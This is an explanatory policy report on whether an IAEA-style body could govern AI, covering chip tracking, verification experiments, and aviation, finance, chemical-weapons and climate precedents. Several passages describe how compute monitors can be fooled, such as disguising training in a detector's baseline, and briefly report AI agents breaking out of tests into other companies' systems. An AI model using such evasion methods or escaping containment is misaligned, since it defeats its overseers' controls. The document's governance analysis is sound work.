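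The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum" and to respect the sovereign rights of states. The agency has about 2,500 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors, and a regular safeguards budget of roughly €160 million a year. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency from 1997 to 2009, used to compare this budget to that of the Vienna police. Member governments kept the agency's whole budget almost flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, while its duties expanded greatly after Iraq.

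Some members also have very weak obligations. The agency long exempted states with little or no nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. In 2005 it decided that these exemptions left it unable to confirm that the states had so little material, and asked them to accept stricter terms. Eleven had still not done so by its latest annual report, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about such states (IAEA, 2025).

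### One rule for five states

Many governments have complained from the start that the system favours countries that already had the bomb. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, India's chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, objected that safeguards would burden poor countries that needed help while leaving the strong ones free. The NPT later made a similar division law. Countries without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, while the five nuclear-weapon states offer a list of civilian plants and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The IAEA said its conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities" in those five countries.

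The five have not kept their side of the bargain very well either. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology also agreed to trade with India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons, so India obtained much of what other countries had received for renouncing nuclear weapons.

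Defenders of the NPT reply that an ordinary member benefits most from its neighbours not having the bomb either. This helps to explain why so few governments have left a treaty that many of them call unfair. Brazil denounced the treaty as discriminatory for thirty years, but it set up a joint inspectorate with Argentina, its old rival, in 1991 and joined the treaty in 1998. It still refuses to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that the nuclear powers should disarm before they ask for more inspections of everyone else.

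## Could an agency like the IAEA oversee AI?

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have different kinds of agency in mind. One would have authority over the largest AI projects, another would help decide which countries may import advanced chips, and a third would mainly supply information that rival governments trust. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

### What the proposals would create

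OpenAI's founders made the shortest proposal, but it would create the strongest agency. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards and restrict how widely developers deploy them. It might also back an agreement to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The founders hoped that companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and that individual countries would then require it. They did not say which states had to join, what members would get in return, or what would happen to a government that refused.

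In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, promote the technology and share its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Trade in other chips would continue, and Belfield cites an estimate that the advanced ones make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The scheme would start with government testing institutes comparing their methods and six companies reporting to a register of chips. Inspections of data centres would come only in the last phase. Belfield expects China would probably stay out, because it objects to American export controls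 and because the United States and its allies fear Chinese spying.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defended the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in 2025 during the bombing of Iran. He says such an agency would mainly need access and credibility. Inspectors would need to know where the biggest data centres are, check that chips are not disappearing and that nobody is carrying model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the systems inside. Credibility would come from expert, international staff whom nearly every government trusts to report only the facts. The rules would be a bare minimum, enough to assure each competitor that the others are taking basic precautions.

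A newer proposal focuses on containment rather than on counting chips. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want developers to start by cutting the most advanced models off from outside networks. This responds to that summer's break-ins, which began in the developers' own tests. Inspectors looking for secret training runs would probably have missed them.

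### Chips in place of uranium

Most of these proposals put chips in the place of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Girish Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, made the fullest case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is detectable, because large training runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply it. They add that it is quantifiable and has a very concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are information that anyone can copy.

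Advanced chip production is more concentrated than the production of sensitive nuclear goods. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and three firms make the special memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control. Brundage also thinks that chip supply chains would be much easier to monitor than nuclear ones.

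However, uranium and plutonium have physical properties that chips lack. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, stress that nuclear materials give off measurable signatures and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces. A chip used last month for forbidden training looks the same today as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to catch the training as it happened or depend on records that the operator could not alter.

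Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear boundary between peaceful and military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run ordinary power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so other countries can sell it fuel on condition that it does neither. AI has no equivalent boundary, because the same model can serve both purposes. AI is also widely used commercially, so an agency that switched off a large data centre could disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, whereas few people notice when the IAEA seals a plutonium store.

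The biggest difference between overseeing nuclear material and overseeing AI is that a trained model is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of controlling a model before and during training. Afterwards, they have to stop anyone from carrying out a small drive or sending the file elsewhere.

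One difference that helps inspectors is that AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Belfield argues that this makes the best chips hard to stockpile, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them, and its suppliers can keep setting conditions.

### How many chips does a frontier model need?

The number of chips in a training run follows from a short formula:

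Chips needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A good chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large run it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that because it has to wait for data from other chips. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

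Hiding 145,000 chips would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, 145,000 chips would draw about 145 megawatts.

But developers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, have estimated that the number needed for language models falls roughly threefold a year. The table shows the effect of two years of progress at that rate and at an assumed faster rate of sixfold a year.

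| For the same capability | Today | After two years, threefold a year | After two years, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips for a 100-day run | 145,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Approximate power | 145 MW | 16 MW | 4 MW |
| Chips for a one-year run | 40,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 |

Within two years at the sixfold rate, the 100-day run would fall below the size that satellites can reliably detect. At the threefold rate it would stay just above that size, but a violator who trained for a year instead would need only 4,400 chips and would also escape notice. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium, by contrast, has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades, and no amount of research will make it possible to build a bomb from a few grams.

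The falling compute requirements also make it harder to set a legal threshold. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual level at which governments give a model extra attention, and says regulators intend to raise it over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. In the threefold case, however, a model as capable as today's would need only 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, which is below even the present threshold. A rising threshold makes sense if the agency is meant to monitor the leading developers. If it is meant to prevent most people from gaining a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, and inspectors have to cover more sites every year.

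A capability threshold and a compute threshold can differ ninefold after two years, but OpenAI's founders wrote of a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", as if the two were nearly interchangeable. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many distant sites.

### Known data centres and hidden ones

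Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of such an agency into three tasks: monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips into them, and finding hidden chips. They found that the eight proposals they studied focus mostly on the known sites. They consider monitoring these sites technically feasible, since inspectors who were unsure what the chips were doing could have the power cut off as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also feasible, because so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips would become impossible first, because a small data centre looks like any of a great many other buildings.

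Epoch AI's records give an idea of how many chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an agency with access to sales records and intelligence could do much better. It would need to, because 1 per cent of the world's stock is 202,000 chips, more than enough for the 145,000-chip run.

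Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agency that tracked every new chip would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that. But if training efficiency improved threefold a year, the same hidden chips could train a far better model after two years, unless most had broken down by then.

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because they saw only what the government declared. Some new agreements still have a similar limit. The planned safeguards for Saudi Arabia's nuclear programme allow snap inspections only at declared sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, inspectors could not make a snap inspection of an undeclared data centre, even if a defector had given them the address.

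Known sites raise an accounting problem like the one the IAEA has at large plutonium plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the owner of a data centre registers everything its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use this to prove that it had not trained a model above some limit. The developer would verify all its declared jobs without revealing their contents, and show that together they used all of its data centres' capacity.

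This works well for a small site. But if a company with a million chips failed to account for 1 per cent of their time over a year, the gap would equal 10,000 chips running continuously for that year. At the speed assumed above, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the usual threshold.

### What verification researchers have demonstrated

In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker was optimistic that AI agreements could be verified if governments prepared early. They would need secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets. They would also need an incomplete inspection system, set up early, that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Researchers have since made real progress on the chip checks, mostly in small experiments.

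The most recent study is Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson's team clamped a sensor onto the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. They trained a program to recognise permitted work, which was either idling or answering prompts, and to flag anything else. They hid short spells of model training among the permitted work. The program detected all 188 of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Because the sensor sits outside the chip, the inspector does not have to trust the operator's software.

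A real data centre would be a harder test. If each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as would happen in a large training run. The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and an operator who did not adapt his tricks to defeat the detector.

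Kimpson did study one way to cheat, in which training is slipped into the recording of permitted work that the inspector makes on the operator's own chips to set the alarm level. When training made up only about 5 per cent of that recording, the detector completely missed a later run in which training shared the chip with permitted work. The detector still caught undisguised training, so testing it on that did not reveal the fault. The IAEA faces a version of this problem whenever a state joins, because everything it later checks depends on whether the first declaration was honest.

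Two studies from earlier in 2026, whose results Kimpson summarises, built detectors using examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's electric current with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips' own instruments. Both detectors did worse against some disguises that were not in their examples. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's caught 43 per cent of the hidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back to at least 98 per cent by adding a second test.

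There is less evidence about whole buildings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from a data centre's total electricity use, but it relies on simulated data because real measurements were not available. Data centre operators could easily fill that gap by releasing some of their measurements.

Another approach is to monitor the cables instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on every cable that links a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it, and gives only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks a random sample of hashes, and the operator must hand the data behind them to a secure facility for checking. If one record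 in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

The device contains no processor that both sides have to trust, which matters because neither the United States nor China would readily rely on the other's chips. It exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to keep the results of forbidden training from leaving a data centre, but it would not prevent the training itself. It also does nothing about data centres that inspectors do not know exist.

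Checking the data means rerunning some of the declared work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), this has to establish that the declared job really produces the claimed result and that nobody could feasibly have made up the declaration without doing the work. The rerun needs computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". The same study concludes that verifying the absence of large training runs "appears difficult".

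Inspectors need no new technology to start visiting data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing inspection methods on chips that American companies have sold abroad. One of its ideas is to ask a buyer at short notice to return a particular chip, which the buyer could not do after reselling it to a smuggler. Such an export programme could become the early, incomplete system that Baker recommended.

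### Can anyone contain software?

Afina and Lewis call the IAEA extraordinarily successful at its own work, but they object to it as a model for AI because AI is software with countless uses and is difficult if not impossible to contain. Open models, they add, make containment harder. Belfield replies that although the finished model may be intangible, training it takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of energy. He is right about today's frontier models, which take a very large building full of equipment to train. His argument weakens as the same capability needs fewer chips, and it never applied to models whose weights are already public.

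They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The events of 2026 have since shown that AI agents can break out of a test and into other companies' systems. That doesn't prove a danger to the whole species, but it is reason enough for a government to want to know what AI systems other countries are running.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable chips, and export controls give them a strong incentive to try. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses,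 criminals and armies, few states will need large stocks of controlled chips anyway.

This is a strong argument against permanent control, but a weaker one against an agency that aims to be useful for ten or fifteen years. The smuggling also took place without an international register of chips, so it shows that the present controls can be evaded but is weaker evidence of how a tracked system would perform.

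Kahn and Horowitz add that nuclear weapons give a country a sudden advantage, because even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat it, while the value of AI grows gradually with performance. They mean this as an objection to the analogy, but it could make an AI agreement easier to keep. If a small violation brings only a small advantage, the agreement can still work when inspectors miss some. It could fail after a single missed violation if one secret training run produced a superintelligence with a lasting lead, which Kahn and Horowitz consider possible but unproven.

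### Should an agreement limit conduct instead?

Klyman and Piliero would make rules about behaviour instead of trying to restrict the technology itself. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted how warships manoeuvred near each other and required notice of dangerous manoeuvres, without limiting the ships themselves. An AI version might require governments to announce large training runs and report dangerous incidents. They also favour the rule in the Outer Space Treaty that makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to control those companies.

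Rules on conduct suit acts that other countries can see. Each navy could watch the other's ships at sea, but other countries cannot see an unannounced training run, so checking a promise to announce runs would again require monitoring chips. Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets through hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The rule on state responsibility is more promising, since the victim of an AI attack has a strong reason to investigate, as Hugging Face did.

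Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy around advanced work, the huge number of users, and how quickly the technology spreads into other systems. He was speaking as an analyst, not for his government.

His argument is aimed at a comprehensive ban and is persuasive against one, because no agency could watch every user. Under the proposals of OpenAI and Belfield, an agency would need to watch only the largest developers. Secrecy is also a problem for these proposals, because military laboratories may do some of the most advanced work, and a government would resist letting foreigners attach sensors there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that methods for checking chips rely on a known,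 legitimate owner who cooperates with the inspectors.

### What can a credible finding achieve?

Brundage uses Iran to show that even an agency with good sensors, honest staff and access to every large data centre could not settle what governments should do about its findings. The IAEA could establish how much uranium Iran had enriched, and he writes that almost nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about the country's nuclear programme, but Iran was bombed anyway.

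The IAEA's inspectors could not determine by measuring uranium whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel disagreed about it. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects it to recur with AI. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had secretly disabled a safety feature that slowed its research. Tracking the largest hundred or thousand would also be much harder.

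Inspectors' findings also go out of date, as the IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium did after the strikes of 2025, and with AI this could happen much sooner. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours or minutes, though nobody knows yet.

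The chip formula gives a rough estimate of how long one such step would take. A country with a million suitable chips under inspection could expel the inspectors and complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about two weeks, if it could make so many chips work together efficiently. After two years of threefold improvement each year, the same result would take less than two days, which is barely enough time to arrange a meeting of diplomats. Automatic measures, such as chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, would be quicker, but a government would have to accept them in advance and could not easily reverse them in a crisis.

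*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) shows that enforcement is weak for chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to a member state at very short notice. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the rules, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation did not officially investigate.

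Wasil does not expect verified agreements to last for ever, and countries comply better in some decades than in others. He still favours such agreements, because one that held for ten or thirty years would give researchers that long to learn how to control advanced AI. On this view, an agency succeeds if it delays the worst competition long enough for them to do so. The calculation above is a reason to doubt that chip inspections alone could delay it for thirty years.

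### Which features would transfer?

**Declarations.** Companies could easily declare their large data centres and biggest training runs, and several American states already require large developers to report on their safety plans. The agency could check the declarations against the sales records of a few chipmakers, an advantage over the early IAEA, which relied heavily on what governments told it. Delay makes this harder, because somebody may later have to find each chip sold without being registered.

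**Inspections.** Inspectors can already count the chips in a known data centre, but to know what those chips did last month, they would need sensors or network devices installed beforehand. Protecting trade secrets is a manageable problem. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. The IAEA similarly reassured West Germany and Japan by limiting routine visits to agreed points.

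A larger difficulty is that an AI agency would have to concentrate on the leading countries, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whereas the NPT demands least of the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for this than the IAEA. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile bases and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one of its missile plants. The two governments agreed to this because each wanted to see the other's weapons destroyed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, doubt that the great powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability between them would look like.

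**Technical standards** are the easiest feature to copy because they depend least on catching cheats. The IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory, but many countries write them into their own laws. Wasil describes the agency's emergency centre, which passes on information after a nuclear accident. The incident register that the 400 scientists want would do a similar job. Competitors also have good reason to share a method for keeping an AI agent inside its test. European law cannot guarantee how an American laboratory sets up its internal tests, although the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that existing European law is sufficient for rogue AI systems.

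**Shared benefits.** An AI agency would have less to offer its members than the IAEA had, because anyone can already download capable models for free. Poorer countries can't get frontier computing power so easily, and Belfield would attract members by offering access to it, along with training and joint projects. But the United States and its allies control the supply of chips, and the agency could promise only what they were willing to sell. Belfield accepts that countries left outside might call the scheme unfair, as many have called the NPT.

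Referral to the Security Council is the feature of the IAEA least worth copying. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not act against either of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, or against a partner that one of them chose to protect. Under Belfield's scheme, the chip-exporting countries would enforce the rules by stopping deliveries, which would not require a UN vote. That could work against a country that depends on imported chips. It would have less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry, and none on the United States unless its allies were willing to refuse to sell chipmaking machines to American companies or make chips for them.

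## What do aviation, finance, climate and research bodies offer instead?

For decades governments have enforced aviation safety and financial rules by restricting business with countries that break them, much as chip exporters would under Belfield's proposal. Other international bodies establish what scientists know, or pay for equipment that no member could afford alone, and cannot punish anyone.

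*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the international work on AI among four model institutions. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would affect.

| Model institution | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
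| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Financial Action Task Force (FATF), IAEA | Persuading countries to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Useful models can also do harm; many countries lack the infrastructure |
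| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computers for safety research | CERN | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

Most of these tasks don't require inspectors. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, a body that only spreads the benefits of AI or aligns national rules doesn't need to monitor anyone. It does need to if it aims to stop states from neglecting safety as they compete, and they expect monitoring to be very difficult across major political divides. In 2023 they found some early international work on standards and expert consensus, but little on certification or on helping countries apply the standards.

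### Aviation: refusing to let planes land

In December 1944, 52 countries signed a convention in Chicago that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is now a UN agency with 193 members. Its council of 36 countries adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences, maintenance and air traffic control. A standard needs a two-thirds vote, so no single country can block it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists.

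A country that doesn't meet an ICAO standard must tell the organisation how its practice differs. Other countries must recognise its aircraft certificates and pilots' licences if its requirements meet the ICAO minimum. If its requirements fall short, other countries may turn its aircraft away.

For almost fifty years nobody systematically checked whether governments applied the standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people, and in 1992 the United States began assessing every government whose airlines flew to American airports. ICAO started compulsory audits of all its members in 1999. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines, and check whether each government has an adequate aviation law and enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors do their work.

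A critical ICAO audit can lead other countries to restrict a state's airlines, as happened to Thailand. In 2015 ICAO reported a "significant safety concern" because Thai officials had been licensing airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's rating. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and made its international airlines requalify for their licences. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until April 2025.

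Other governments, not ICAO, punished Thailand. ICAO's audit gave them a respectable reason to use a power they already had, since every country decides which foreign airlines may enter its airspace. An international airline has little value if it can't land abroad, but a large country that is willing to lose foreign routes can resist this pressure. ICAO issued a similar warning about Russia in 2022, after Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register, but Russian airlines kept flying them at home and to friendly countries.

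### Finance: a list that banks read

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it issued its first forty recommendations within a year. It later began to combat the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes too. FATF has about 40 members, but together with nine regional partner bodies it covers more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries visit each one, compare its laws with the recommendations and judge whether the laws have any effect.

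FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have agreed a plan to correct them. FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions involving countries on the "black list", and to take stronger measures in the worst cases. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in 2022.

FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its power comes from banks, which check customers from a listed country more closely or stop serving them because the checks cost too much. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that being on the grey list reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that worry investors. But governments clearly dislike being listed. Pakistan,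 which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 required actions to get off it. During that time, its courts convicted the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba of financing terrorism.

FATF has been better at changing laws than at stopping crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered money. FATF also treats powerful countries leniently. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for the transparency of company ownership, but FATF did not put the country on either list.

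A small group of countries that supply chips, manufacturing equipment and computing services could publish a list of governments that don't supervise their AI developers properly. Chip sellers and cloud companies would then have to check customers from those countries more carefully, as banks do with customers from countries on FATF's lists. The group could start without a treaty or the consent of the listed countries, which makes this the quickest of the four mechanisms to copy. Its list would have the same bias as FATF's, because the United States would help write it and would be unlikely to appear on it.

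### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, who also worked on the study by Ho and colleagues, and his co-authors combine features of both bodies in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for national oversight and certify the countries that meet them. An AI company would deal only with its own government's regulator. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. They suggest that certification could depend on a country applying both bans, so that each new member would make it more expensive to stay outside.

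Belfield's plan for domestic regulation shows what such standards might contain. Companies would first have to tell their government about a planned frontier training run, then submit evidence that it was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. They would also report their large data centres and let outsiders test a model before release. The standards could also cover protection against theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which means none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

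Certifying countries has a practical advantage over an international inspectorate. A government that would never let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres might let a few auditors interview its regulators and read their files. But the auditors would know only what the national regulator knew. If American officials had not heard about OpenAI's message board in May 2026, an audit of those officials would not have uncovered it.

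The import ban would be hard to apply because a pump designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other pump, whereas an airliner has its registration painted on the fuselage. A ban on the direct sale of AI services would be easier to enforce because a government can order cloud companies and payment firms to cut off a foreign supplier, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

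Belfield objects that bodies like ICAO have no non-proliferation treaty behind them, which his Secure Chips Agreement is meant to provide. Under the aviation convention, every country may have airlines, and the rules only have to make them safe. Almost everybody wants safe airlines, because passengers avoid those that crash. But a government that runs a secret AI project for its army may gain a great deal from breaking the rules, and losing some export markets may not deter it.

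The two schemes are more alike than this objection suggests, since Trager and colleagues would also deny chips to countries outside the system. Both would be weak against a country that others depend on. Thailand gave way because it needed Japanese and American airports more than Japan or the United States needed Thai airlines. Few governments seem likely to ban American AI products because an auditor found American oversight inadequate.

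### One treaty with inspectors, and one without

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons both deal with technology that has many civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a support office with a handful of staff and no inspectors.

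OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in 2023 with the last American stocks. In a normal year they also visit about 240 commercial plants that make or use chemicals of concern. Inspectors are allowed to see enough to confirm that a plant is not making weapons, but the company can cover equipment or withhold documents that would reveal its trade secrets. The American chemical industry helped design these rules through trial inspections before the treaty, and supported the result.

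The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors revealed the programme and that the treaty did nothing to expose it. In 1995 governments began negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. It also argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. American drug companies, unlike the chemical manufacturers, had opposed routine visits.

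Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The comparison supports them, but less strongly than it seems to, because biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which takes large plants to make. But someone can grow a dangerous bacterium from a single vial, using the same equipment as a vaccine factory, and destroy the culture before inspectors arrive. Governments may have left inspectors out of the biological treaty partly because they doubted that inspections would work. When British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts denied everything and the visits were inconclusive.

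While a model is being trained, AI resembles chemistry, because inspectors could visit a large data centre and protect its trade secrets much as the OPCW does. A finished model is more like the vial, because anyone who has a copy can make more. The chemical industry's experience also suggests that AI companies should take part in trial inspections before governments negotiate a treaty, because companies are likely to fight a system designed without them.

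Even under the chemical weapons treaty, members have never used their strongest power, the "challenge inspection." Any member may demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the other country may not refuse. Despite the treaty, the United States passed a law in 1998 that allows the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. An American president would probably want the same exception for AI laboratories that work for the Pentagon.

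### Climate: governments approve every line

Two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Hundreds of unpaid scientists assess the published literature and write chapters, which other experts and governments review in several rounds. The scientists then draft a short summary for policymakers.

Government delegates approve this summary line by line in a session of about a week. The chair puts each sentence on a screen and asks for objections. Delegates can propose different wording, but the scientists are in the room and can reject any wording that contradicts the chapters. A sentence passes only when nobody objects. The long chapters do not go through this process.

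The procedure gives the summary force because a government that has agreed to a sentence finds it awkward to dispute the science later, when the same countries negotiate about emissions. The first report, published in 1990, provided the scientific basis for the UN climate convention of 1992. But approval does not bind governments. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

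Line-by-line approval also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they deleted charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some developing countries feared would be used against them in negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

An AI version of the IPCC would need governments to agree on the wording of findings about, for example, how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Climate scientists rely on published measurements, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their models and choose what to release. The IPCC is also slow. Its sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, so a review of AI on that schedule would have begun before researchers invented the design behind today's language models and ended after the release of ChatGPT. An AI panel could publish short updates and ask governments to approve only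 a few central findings every year or two.

### CERN: sharing a machine

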